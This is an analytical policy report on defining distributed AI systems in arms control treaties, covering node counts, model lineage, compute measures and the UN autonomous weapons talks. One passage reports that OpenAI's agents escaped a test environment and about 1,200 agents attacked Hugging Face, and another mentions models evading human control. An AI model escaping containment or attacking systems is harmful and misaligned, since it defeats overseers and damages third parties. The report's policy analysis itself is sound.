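# Defining a distributed AI system in a treaty by node count and shared model lineage

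## What the definition has to do

A distributed AI system is a group of machines or programs, possibly far apart, that work together over a network closely enough to count as one system. A treaty that limits AI systems needs a rule for where one system ends and the next begins. It is rarely unclear what counts as one missile, but the owner of a thousand copies of an AI model running in several countries can describe them as one system or as a thousand, whichever keeps them under the limit.

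A treaty could define a distributed AI system by counting the autonomous nodes in its network and then checking whether the AI models inside them share a lineage. A node is one unit of the network, and the drafters have to decide whether that unit is a chip, a server, a running program or a vehicle. A node is autonomous if it can choose and carry out actions toward a task without a human deciding each one. A model's lineage is the chain of copying, further training, merging or imitation that links it to the models it came from. Whether this definition is usable depends on what treaty definitions are for, and the older arms treaties are the best guide to that.

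### The jobs of a treaty definition

A definition in an arms control treaty determines what the parties limit, when their duties begin, and what inspectors may look for. The now-expired New START treaty, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010 to limit strategic nuclear arms, did all of this in a few articles.

Article II of New START capped each country at 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The negotiators never defined "strategic offensive arms", the treaty's subject. According to the State Department's analysis in the U.S. Senate's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), they listed particular systems and defined those, in words broad enough to cover modernised replacements. They also specified that if a country stored a missile in separate stages, the first stage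 counted as the missile. An AI treaty can similarly do without a general definition of AI if it defines what it counts.

Article III tied the start of each duty to an event. A missile came under the treaty when it first left its production facility, a silo launcher when the silo first had a closed door, and a bomber when its airframe first came out of the assembly building. Each of these events happens once, at a place the other side can watch. A running AI program has no comparable event, because it can start within moments on a computer that was already on and stop again the same afternoon.

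Article XI let inspectors visit bases to check the numbers and types each side had declared, including the number of warheads on a deployed missile. Article III made this possible by equating the number of warheads with the number of reentry vehicles, the casings that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. Inspectors could count the casings without learning anything about a warhead's design.

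How much detail a definition needs depends on how much the parties intend to check. The Trench blog's *A Middle East Zone Free from Non-conventional Weapons (4)* notes that agreements without verification don't define the weapons they cover, while the 1991 START treaty had an annex of 124 defined terms. Drafters tend to define purely military hardware by technical features such as size, payload and range. They define technologies with civilian uses by the purpose for which someone holds the item, as in the chemical and biological weapons treaties.

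A definition can be too narrow, too wide or impossible to check. Before the First World War, states had banned poison gas only when projectiles released it, as Lamberth and Scharre recount in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), so Germany was technically within the rules when it released chlorine from canisters at the Second Battle of Ypres. A treaty that declared "No AI" would be too wide. Nobody could be sure which technologies it covered, and it would cover so many that Lamberth and Scharre compare it to nineteenth-century states renouncing industrialisation.

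Definitions that inspectors cannot check are surprisingly common in nuclear law. In *Toward Verifiable Definitions of a Nuclear Weapon*, Glaser (2023) reviews formal definitions from 1954 onward and finds that they rest on what a weapon does when it explodes, which no inspector can confirm on a visit. New START's negotiators worked around this by having the host declare its warheads and inspectors use neutron counts to confirm that other objects present were non-nuclear. That check would still miss a weapon with uranium and no plutonium, which gives off too few neutrons to register.

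Sometimes inspectors cannot see the feature that matters. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked identical from outside, although the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20. Nuclear inspectors can then use physical measurements that experts on both sides accept, but the same paper finds no equivalent for AI that could reveal harmful behaviour in advance.

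### Weights, copies and training

A modern AI model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, computers adjust these numbers until the network performs well. The weights are stored in a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and anyone who copies it has the complete model.

A running copy is a set of model weights that a computer has loaded and is using. One weights file can supply as many running copies as the owner has chips for, and the file remains when a copy stops. A company with a single model might run fifty copies at night and fifty thousand at noon, but it would count as having one model both times under a limit on the number of models.

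Fine-tuning is further training that starts from existing weights. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical records, for example. This changes the weights and the model's behaviour, but most of its abilities still come from the original. In distillation, a developer trains another model to imitate the outputs of a strong model, which transfers abilities without copying any weights. A treaty that covered only exact copies would miss fine-tuned models. Even comparing weights could well fail to identify distilled models.

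In distributed training, hardware at several sites trains one model. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) describe a common method, data parallelism, in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. Several copies of the model train at the same time, each on its own share of the data. Training changes each copy's weights a little, the copies synchronise their changes over the network, and the cycle repeats.

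### Three things called a distributed AI system

People use the phrase "distributed AI system" for at least three arrangements, and a limit written for one may make little sense for another.

A training network is a group of machines that together produce a single model. Developers have practical reasons to spread these machines across sites. Kryś and colleagues put the power demand of the largest training runs in 2025 well above 100 megawatts, which is hard to obtain at one site, and they name GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models trained across several data centres. Training across sites used to require very fast connections. Newer algorithms reduce the synchronising, often by as much as a factor of 500, and the contributors who trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised their machines only once every 38 minutes. Fast connections or a shared building therefore no longer reliably show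 where one system ends.

Kryś and colleagues would reserve the word "distributed" for networks with a central coordinator, and they call community efforts without one "decentralised". The difference matters to a treaty, even if both kinds train one model at many sites, because a fully decentralised network would have no central coordinator to declare it or switch it off. Nobody had yet built such a network when they wrote.

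An operator can create a team of software agents by running many copies of a model that has finished training. Agents are programs that plan steps, use tools such as a web browser, and act with little supervision. One copy might divide up a job, hundreds of others do the parts, and a few more check the results. The model's weights can stay the same throughout. The copies may all run in one building, so the work can be distributed even when the hardware is not.

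A distributed system can also be a group of physical machines, such as drones. Each carries its own computer, often with its own copy of a model, and shares what it senses over a radio link. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach. A drone that does this by itself is one autonomous machine, but a hundred of them would form a distributed system if they also coordinated, say by dividing targets among themselves. Arms inspectors would find this kind of system the most familiar, because they can count the drones in a hangar.

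### A sample clause and its four tests

The discussion needs some definite wording to work on. The following clause is an illustration written for this report, and it has no official standing. It would apply a treaty's limits to:

> a set of 1,000 or more autonomous nodes that exchange information in pursuit of a common task and whose models share a lineage

The clause contains four tests: number, autonomy, connection and lineage.

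The number test is meant to capture dangers that come with scale, such as more drones than an air defence can engage or more simultaneous break-in attempts than a network's defenders can follow. It also keeps small users outside the definition. The figure of 1,000 is a placeholder, chosen because it is round.

Autonomy matters because human attention does not set the pace of an autonomous system. The clause would cover a thousand drones that one officer launches and leaves to find their own targets, if they met the other tests, but not a thousand drones with a pilot each. Many cases fall in between, such as a drone that has a human pilot for most of its flight but none for the last 500 metres. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article on the debate over autonomous weapons, argues that it is unrealistic to treat autonomy as a yes-or-no matter and favours a spectrum that depends on the function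 in question. But a clause that counts autonomous nodes has to classify each node as autonomous or not. The test also fits training networks badly, since their chips mostly run a prewritten program.

The connection test requires nodes to exchange information and share a common task. This should allow the clause to cover a group that acts together but exclude a thousand copies of one chatbot answering unrelated customers. The test's weak point is that nodes could stay out of contact until the day of an operation. Glaser raises a similar worry about nuclear weapons, which a state might store partly disassembled. Crews inserted the nuclear components of the first implosion bombs only hours before use, and AI nodes could connect much faster than that.

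The definition uses lineage to test whether nodes are alike, because copies and close descendants of one model are likely to share its flaws and respond similarly to the same input. A single fault or hidden instruction could therefore affect all thousand nodes at once. The test should also stop an owner from avoiding the definition by fine-tuning each copy slightly and declaring a thousand separate models. It also excludes loose networks of unrelated programs from different makers that only exchange data.

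The clause covers only systems that meet all four tests, so an operator can escape it by failing any one, and it therefore risks repeating the error of the old gas ban. It is also very broad in another respect, because "a common task" can be any task. A thousand agents processing insurance claims would fall under it as readily as a thousand armed drones. Drafters dealing with a technology that has civilian uses have usually defined it by purpose, and sometimes this has worked. The ban on blinding lasers covers lasers specifically designed to blind, whatever their power, and Lamberth and Scharre judge it a success so far. The case for counting instead is that an inspector can establish a number more easily than an intention, provided the things to be counted are visible.

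Complexity is another drawback. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally held up better in wartime than conditional rules. Complicated counting rules worked between Washington and Moscow, but those treaties needed only two parties and restricted what each side built in peacetime, not what it did in war. An AI treaty with many members would not automatically have either advantage.

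### Existing texts

None of the treaties or official drafts examined defines an AI system by node count or shared lineage. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI (2024) covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Article 2 allows for differences in autonomy between systems, but it contains no number and no rule for telling one system from two. Article 3 excludes national defence.

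The convention was not in force as of September 2026. It needs five ratifications. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the European Union's in May, and it was still the only one in September, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). There is less existing agreement to draw on for military uses, because the UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with two more years of discussion planned and no commitment to binding rules, as CNA reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

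The closest texts are two unofficial drafts against superintelligence: the model treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Both group networked chips into clusters and measure each cluster by its computing power, but neither includes a test of model lineage.

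## What counts as one node

The sample clause sets a limit of 1,000 nodes, but people use the word "node" for different things. In data centres it usually refers to hardware. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) describes a GPU node as a server with several graphics chips, typically eight. Drafters who adopted that usage would be counting servers, although the clause is about autonomous nodes.

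Suppose an operator has 500 servers at four sites. Each server has eight chips and runs one copy of a model, and each copy serves 64 agent sessions at once. An agent session is one agent's continuous work on a task, with its own instructions and its own record of what it has done so far. The size of this service depends on the unit:

| Unit | Calculation | Nodes | Compared with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
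| Site | 4 data centres | 4 | Under |
| Server | 125 at each site | 500 | Under |
| Running copy | 1 per server | 500 | Under |
| Chip | 500 × 8 | 4,000 | 4 times the threshold |
| Agent session | 500 × 64 | 32,000 | 32 times the threshold |
| Physical vehicle | None | 0 | Under |

An operator would need 1,000 servers to reach the threshold if the treaty counted servers, but only 16 servers if it counted sessions. Counting sessions therefore makes the limit more than 60 times stricter, which is probably a bigger change than negotiators would ever make to the threshold itself.

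### Chips, servers, sites and vehicles

A chip count measures how much computing an operator could do, regardless of current use, so it tracks the risk that someone will train a dangerous model or suddenly run many agents. Manufacturers know how many chips they sell, and inspectors can count chips in a data centre, but everyone else has to estimate. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, the research group Epoch AI estimates the capacity of five leading developers from power disclosures, financial filings and analysts' figures. Some chips may be missing from the records altogether. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes as consistent with smuggling.

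Chips also differ in computing power. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that their combined capacity equals that of 2 million NVIDIA H100 chips. Each TPU therefore had the capacity of about 2.5 H100s on average, but a plain count would treat a TPU and an H100 as equal. The two unofficial superintelligence drafts avoid this problem by using computing power instead of a chip count.

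Servers are easier to count, since an inspector can walk along the racks. But manufacturers decide how many chips go into each one. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 system links 72 chips so closely that they can work as a unit. The operator's 4,000 chips would fill 500 ordinary servers or 56 of these systems. A server count is therefore a less accurate way to count chips, and it doesn't measure any separate risk.

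Sites are the most visible unit. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes tracking the construction of large data centres through satellite images and permits, which doesn't require access to the sites. But a site can be almost any size. The Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. It would count as one node, while the operator with 4,000 chips would count as four. The number of sites does affect how hard a system would be to shut down, because the authorities would have to reach every one.

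For drones and other machines that move, the vehicle is the obvious unit. A vehicle count measures how many machines can reach a place and do damage, and inspectors can count vehicles in storage. But they can't tell from the outside whether a vehicle is autonomous, and a software update could change that overnight. The count also leaves out any model that steers the machines from a distant data centre.

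### Running copies and agent sessions

Counting each running copy of a model as one node seems a natural choice for a treaty concerned with shared lineage. That count is how many copies an operator would have to stop if the model turned out to have a dangerous fault. Only the operator, and perhaps the cloud company that rents out the servers, can observe it directly.

However, it is not always clear what counts as one copy. vLLM's *DeepSeek R1*, a guide to running that large Chinese model, uses one server with eight chips by default. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a single serving system for DeepSeek that spans 12 servers. Some servers process the incoming text and others generate the reply, and the system divides parts of the model among many chips. If the operator in the example used this arrangement, its 500 servers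 would make up 41 systems, with eight servers left over. Drafters would still have to decide whether each system was one copy or more, since both groups of servers must hold the model's weights.

The number of running copies also changes. Many cloud services start a copy when requests arrive and shut it down when they stop, so that several models can share the same chips. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, measured start times for six fairly small models. With existing software, a start took 57 to 85 seconds. Loading the weights took only 5–11% of that time, and most of the rest went on preparation that every server repeated. The researchers cut the start time to between 11 and 21 seconds by letting servers share the results of this preparation and doing some of the work in advance.

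The number of running copies can vary widely. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a review of such services, describes automatic scaling from zero to thousands of instances. The language-teaching service in *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026) is smaller and runs between one and eight copies, depending on demand. In a test before launch, it rose to five copies and fell back to one, so an inspector who visited at a quiet time would have counted one copy instead of five.

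Agent sessions come closest to what the clause means by an autonomous node. Their number measures how many tasks agents can pursue at the same time, so it tracks risks such as many simultaneous break-in attempts. Outsiders cannot see the sessions, and even the operator can count them only through its own software.

The number of sessions per copy, 64 in the example, can also change. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a hardware test in which a growing number of simulated agents share one system. Operators choose how many agents to run by trading the system's total output against the speed each agent gets. The operator in the example could halve its node count by running 32 faster sessions on each server, but it would lose some total output.

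Newer equipment, by contrast, increases the number of agents an operator can run. NVIDIA advertises that its GB300 system runs up to 20 times as many concurrent agents per megawatt as its previous generation, for one model at a set speed. Epoch AI found that industry-wide capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An operator that matched this gain in agents per unit of computing capacity, without adding capacity, would go from 32,000 sessions to about 57,000 in a year.

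Agents can also start other agents. SemiAnalysis, which studies AI hardware, describes sessions that launch bursts of short-lived sub-agents, each beginning with a fresh record. The developer of the model Kimi K2.5 says it can direct up to 100 sub-agents. Ten sessions that each did this would amount to 1,010 nodes, just over the threshold, and this could happen without anyone choosing that number. The operator's 32,000 sessions might belong to 32,000 customers, or to about 317 customers, each with one agent that had started 100 others.

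Whether the helpers count as autonomous nodes depends on the definition of autonomy. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* explains that the programming company Cursor divides its agents into planners, which split up a goal, and workers, which carry out the pieces. The two roles can use different companies' models. Under the definition used here, the workers count because no human decides each of their actions. If a node also had to choose its own tasks, only the planners would count, and the number of nodes could drop from thousands to a handful.

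### How many agents work together now

Groups of more than a thousand agents already exist. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 concurrent agents resolved a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. They worked in groups, exchanged messages and ran their own code, and they reached the answer about 88 hours after the first of them started. Nearly 100 agents had already settled a related question in about 50 hours. According to CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in summer 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment.

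A threshold of 1,000 sessions would have narrowly covered the attack, but it would have missed the 100 agents that solved the smaller problem. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* gives several reasons to doubt that the number of agents closely tracks the danger. Anthropic found that its Claude Opus 5.5 model improved most when the number of agents rose from one to ten. A hundred agents did far better than ten or thirty in a two-hour test, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. Noam Brown, who works on agent teams at OpenAI, had no evidence that the fluid problem needed 10,000 agents and gave the teamwork less than a tenth of the credit.

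The same article quotes an estimate by Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher, of how well agents divide up work. Economists usually model output as proportional to the number of workers raised to a power, λ, which is 1 if twice as many workers do twice as much. Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of agents running one recent OpenAI model, so a hundredfold increase in agents would yield only 10 to 25 times as much work per hour.

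However, researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley found that teams beat single agents on certain tests even when the single agents had plenty of time, and that the single agent failed one task completely. For now, a session count still seems to be a better measure of speed than of ability. It is useful against cyberattacks because defenders have limited time to respond. It is a much weaker measure of whether a system can invent something dangerous, which depends mostly on the model.

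### Peak, average or installed maximum

Once drafters have chosen a unit, they have to decide when to count it. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces figures showing that DeepSeek's own service used 278 servers at its peak and 226.75 on average over 24 hours in February 2025. DeepSeek would therefore have exceeded a limit of 250 servers at its peak but not on average. The company moved servers to research and training at night, so the number installed did not fall when the number running the service did.

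A peak count suits dangers that depend on how much happens at once, since a swarm that runs for only an hour can do damage even if there is little activity for the rest of the month. But a brief surge in ordinary business, or an agent that recruits too many helpers, could put a state in violation of the treaty. The operator would also need to keep a continuous record, because nobody can reconstruct a peak from occasional inspections.

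Averaging the node count over time keeps such accidents from pushing a system over the threshold, but it can also hide an entire operation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* describes a project in which thousands of agents analysed data on mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. If there were 3,000 of them, the average would be 67 over a day and about 2 over a month. If all 10,000 agents in the mathematics project had run for the full 88 hours, they would have averaged about 1,200 over a 30-day month, which is above the threshold, but only about 400 over 90 days. Averaging over an hour or less would put both projects above the threshold.

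Adding up every agent that ran during the period would measure turnover. If each session in the example lasted one hour, the operator would use 768,000 agents a day but never run more than 32,000 at once.

An installed maximum is the largest number of nodes that the operator's hardware could support. It doesn't change at night, and inspectors could work it out from equipment they can see. But it counts capacity that may never run an agent, and it depends on which model is assumed. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses a similar method to estimate how many artificial minds the world's computers could support, and the answer varies with the benchmark model. The paper considers a model as small as Llama-2 7B, which needs a tiny fraction of the computing power of the largest models.

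The treaty also needs a rule for idle nodes. Agents often pause while a tool runs, for about a second in the typical case that Artificial Analysis simulates. If paused agents didn't count, the total would change from moment to moment, so it makes more sense to count each session from start to finish.

Reserves are harder to count. To speed up starts, Kim and colleagues kept programs waiting on each server with all the preparation done that doesn't depend on a particular model. Such a program contains no model and does nothing, yet it can become a running copy within seconds. New START caps deployed arms and sets a higher cap that includes reserves. An AI treaty could similarly limit the sessions that run in any hour and set a separate ceiling on how many the hardware could start. The hourly limit would fit the danger better, but the ceiling would still work if the operator's records were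 unreliable.

### Identifying agents

A session count would be easier to maintain if every agent had its own ID number. Engineers have begun to propose this for commercial reasons, since website operators want to know who is responsible for the agents they deal with. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) would extend a common login standard with separate fields for the agent's model, version, provider and instance. These fields would suit a treaty because inspectors could count the instances and group them by model. A fingerprint of the model would not be enough because, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out, it groups agents from the same release but cannot distinguish between instances.

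These schemes cannot yet provide a full count of agents. Existing methods for identifying software rely on someone who controls the computers and can vouch for what runs on them, but agents move between organisations that share no such authority. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes this problem and notes that vendors such as Microsoft and Okta have introduced their own identifiers. *AI Identity* (2026) finds no technical standard that covers the whole process by which people and agents delegate work. An agent could therefore start a hundred helpers that all act under its identifier, and the register would show only one agent.

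Lawyers have run into the same problem. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an agent that makes 17 copies of itself to improve a home internet connection. Some part of this group then breaks into a defence contractor's network. The law could treat the original and its copies as 18 agents or as one. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess whether a model might evade human control, but doesn't specify which part of a system with millions of instances would be evading it.

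Arbel and colleagues use "thin identity" to mean connecting each action to a responsible human, which is enough for some purposes. "Thick identity" means sorting the AIs themselves into units with stable goals, so that penalties can influence them. The paper's example is a pair of twins who are each content as long as either succeeds. Punishing one twin would not deter the other, so the law should treat the pair as a single agent.

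That may be the right approach to liability, but it would not work for a numerical limit. A thousand agents that cooperated perfectly would share one set of goals and count as one node, but they would count as a thousand if they worked at cross purposes. The limit would therefore be loosest for closely coordinated groups, which are the ones the treaty is most meant to restrict.

### Is the individual the model, the copy or the conversation?

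Philosophers who ask what sort of individual an AI might be have not settled on a unit either. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the main candidates. One is the model itself, but it behaves very differently in different conversations. Another is a particular piece of hardware, but one conversation can pass through servers in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip handles many conversations at once. For the same reason, an inspector could not count sessions by looking at the machines.

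In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers identifies the individual with the thread of a conversation and its memory, so an agent can survive a change of model. Beckmann and Butlin disagree because a model carries forward internal representations that never appear in the text. Researchers found, for example, that Claude had chosen the rhyme "rabbit" before it began to write the line that ended with it. A new model would receive only the words so far and might choose a different rhyme, so Beckmann and Butlin conclude that one conversation can contain a succession of minds. They also take seriously the view that all the conversations in which a model adopts the same character belong to one individual. On that view, the operator's 32,000 sessions could count as one individual.

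Birch, whom they criticise, goes to the opposite extreme. He thinks the successive steps of a model's computation are too loosely connected to form a lasting individual. Each step produces only a word or part of a word, so a count of steps would pass a million within a minute.

The disagreement between Chalmers and his critics affects how a treaty should handle model upgrades. During the work on the fluid equations, OpenAI moved its agents to a newer version of the model. If a change of model creates a new individual, the upgrade replaced every node, and an operator might argue that the declared system no longer existed and a new one had begun. If the thread is the individual, the same nodes continued through the upgrade. A treaty that counts sessions should therefore specify that a session survives a change of model.

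Drafters can write a rule for counting nodes without resolving the philosophy. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that even personhood is a bundle of obligations that societies confer to solve practical problems, and a node is a much more modest concept than a person. For teams of software agents, the best unit is the session. Sessions are hard to observe, but their number tracks how many actions can happen at once. For drones, the number of vehicles does the same, and inspectors can see them.

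## When separate nodes form one autonomous system

A thousand vehicles or agent sessions reach the sample clause's threshold only if they are autonomous and belong to one system. The clause covers both conditions in a few words. Diplomats recently spent three years on similar questions about weapons, and their drafts are the best available evidence of how well such wording works.

### The UN text on autonomous weapons

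The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a UN treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members asked a Group of Governmental Experts to agree on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether that instrument would be binding. According to a United Nations transcript, the group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, maintained a draft known as the rolling text.

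The draft began by characterising the weapons, and its wording for how the parts of a weapon system were joined kept changing. The September 2025 version described an "integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components", according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The December version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), changed this to a "functionally integrated combination". The added word emphasises what the parts do together. A drone and a computer in another country could therefore form one system if the drone needed the computer to find its targets.

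By mid-2026 the phrase "functionally integrated" had moved. Sari (2026), a professor of international law, quotes the chair's draft as "one or more weapons and functionally integrated technological components". Read literally, this requires only the components to be integrated, while the weapons can have any relation to one another. The change may only have tidied the wording, but lawyers would argue over it in a treaty with a numerical limit.

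Israel considered "functionally integrated" ambiguous and potentially too broad. In the last week of talks, the chair suggested components that "operate together" instead. Norway, Belgium, Denmark and South Africa, among others, supported the change in the debate on 1 September (United Nations, 2026). South Africa liked the new wording because it covers functions that a weapon performs as part of a broader set of systems. The two phrases would lead to much the same count of systems, because both join parts by what they do together and neither mentions distance or ownership.

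The characterisation remained open almost to the end. Another United Nations (2026) transcript shows that on 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair asked delegates not to discuss paragraph 25, which contained it, because the wording might still change. The group adopted its report by consensus under the official date of 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. The chair had stopped the clock, which diplomats do to meet a deadline officially when talks run past it. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

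### Capability and purpose

Shortly before the adoption, the chair read out the understandings on which the group had worked, and a United Nations transcript records them. The words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them in paragraph 25. A system therefore qualifies by what it can do, regardless of its intended purpose or primary function. Some states had proposed wording based on those two criteria, but the group did not adopt it.

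States had disagreed over the wording in the final week. Israel wanted the text to refer to components that operate together "to" identify, select and engage a target, which would tie the components more closely to those functions. Britain, Norway, Canada and Belgium preferred "can". Ireland had warned that a reference to design would open a loophole, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript of the debate on 31 August.

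Under the chair's understanding, a state could not exempt a swarm of armed drones by calling it a surveillance system. This departs from the usual practice of defining technologies with civilian uses by their purpose, and it should make verification easier, since engineers can test what a machine does but not what its owner intends. However, the chair's statement does not specify whether a drone is "capable" when it has suitable hardware or only once someone has installed the targeting software. A treaty that counts drones would have to choose, because the first reading could cover most armed drones with a good camera and processor, while the second would let a state add a thousand autonomous nodes overnight by downloading software to them.

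The characterisation may also not cover software agents. Israel, Japan, Greece and South Korea supported adding "with lethal force". Belgium objected that this could exclude weapons with no inherent lethal or kinetic capability, such as cyber weapons. The December draft already covered weapons used only to damage objects or cause injury, but it would cover a thousand agents breaking into a company's network only if they counted as a weapon.

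### How much a human has to decide

The December draft covers a system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. Identifying means recognising something as a possible target, selecting means choosing it for attack, and engaging means attacking it. The group dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December, according to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026).

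When "and" joins the three verbs, a weapon has to do all three to qualify. A state could then avoid the definition by giving a human a nominal role in one of them, such as confirming a list of objects the machine has already identified. A bill in the U.S. Congress uses "identify, select, or engage", which would cover a machine that only finds targets for human gunners. The U.S. Defense Department's test uses only two verbs, select and engage, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

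Sari, who also wrote the Lieber Institute article, would return to those two and count identification as part of selection. He argues that humans and machines share the work of identification even in a highly autonomous weapon. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon, circles over an area, compares any radar signal it detects with a stored library and dives at the radar if the signal matches. People decided beforehand that hostile radars were lawful targets and assembled the library, but the weapon finds the particular radar. A person can decide in advance that rocket launchers are legitimate targets, but not whether an object a sensor later detects is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

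People nearly always give a weapon some instructions about its targets, so the drafters needed a rule on how much instruction excludes a weapon from the definition. Under the December draft, a system still qualifies if an operator sets the parameters of the target. A second sentence, added to the paragraph by the final week, excluded a system when the people planning or carrying out an attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets".

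Norway gave examples of how it understood the exclusion. An enemy vehicle with a certain licence plate would be a specific target. A convoy of tanks moving down a certain road would be a specific group because its members are together in space and time, but three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield would not be a group. The chair's recorded explanation is similar but relies less on geography. A specific group is one the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the system selects which members to attack, the system still falls under the characterisation.

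Bangladesh, Panama, Colombia and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) preferred "group of specific targets". Bangladesh explained that under the chair's word order, a system might pick out individual targets within a broader category, while under the alternative a human would have to determine each one. Spain thought a second "specific" added nothing but would accept it where the chair had put it.

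The word order could decide whether a swarm counts as autonomous. Suppose an officer picks out a convoy of 40 tanks and launches 100 drones, which divide the tanks among themselves. On the chair's understanding, the exclusion applies because the officer has determined a specific group, even though no human decided which drone would hit which tank. Bangladesh's wording would exclude the swarm only if a human had determined each of the 40 tanks. If the officer had told the drones to attack any tank within ten kilometres, the swarm would fall under the characterisation on either wording.

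Capability is supposed to decide what the text covers, but the example shows that the exclusion depends on the order an officer gives. The same drones could therefore be outside the definition one day and inside it the next. That is workable for rules about how armies fight, but not for a limit on how many autonomous drones a country may own, because inspectors looking at drones in a hangar cannot tell what orders will be given later. A treaty with a numerical limit would have to keep the capability test and either drop the exclusion or confine it to drones that cannot choose targets at all. Under the second option, a drone with AI for the last 500 metres would count only if it could look for a vehicle by itself as well as follow one its pilot had marked.

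Delegates also disagreed about time. Ireland, which shared a concern Brazil had raised, argued that an operator's judgement about a target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates. The chair suggested that the exclusion should apply only if the operator also determined the moment of engagement. China replied that armies have used passively triggered weapons since the First World War, and that an operator cannot know in advance when these will go off. The added condition would bring many weapons that nobody considers autonomous under the definition. Britain suggested that the operator determine the "circumstances" of engagement instead, but Singapore pointed out that nobody can determine the weather or what an adversary will do. The chair's explanation of the exclusion on the last day contained no time limit.

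### The November decision

States agreed on the text but differed widely over its purpose. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. Türkiye accepted paragraph 25 as a description that created no obligations and opposed using the group's work as a basis for a binding treaty. Austria had expected much more but wanted negotiations to start from the result. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. The ICRC had also urged states to protect the characterisation, which its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls "workable and principled".

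Some of the late deletions directly affect a numerical limit, which has to apply to the possession of weapons. The December draft contained a commitment not to manufacture, acquire or stockpile weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. The chair removed the corresponding paragraph in the last week because some states would not accept "shall" and a weaker verb might have diluted existing obligations. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia and the United States insisted on further changes, and that the final text no longer refers to design and development. The remaining text mostly covers the use of weapons.

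The convention's members took up the report at a review conference in November 2026. They gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A binding protocol remains possible. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, most states supported a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, and the mandate refers to developing an instrument because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations the month before.

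The talks are evidence that rival military powers can agree on a functional definition of autonomy. They are weaker evidence that those powers would keep such a definition in a treaty that imposes limits. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* notes that the September text is non-binding, and states argue harder over a definition when it determines what they have to give up.

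### One swarm or a hundred weapons

The drafts from September 2025 to mid-2026 all refer to "one or more weapons", and the understandings the chair recorded for the final paragraph add no minimum number, so a single drone can qualify. By contrast, the treaty on cluster munitions includes a number in its definition.

The wording can cover a swarm of 100 armed drones as one system or as 100. The swarm as a whole is a combination of 100 weapons and the technology that links them, but each drone is also a combination of one weapon and its own technology. Nothing in the drafts favours either reading, and the choice makes no difference to most of the rules, such as the ban on attacking civilians.

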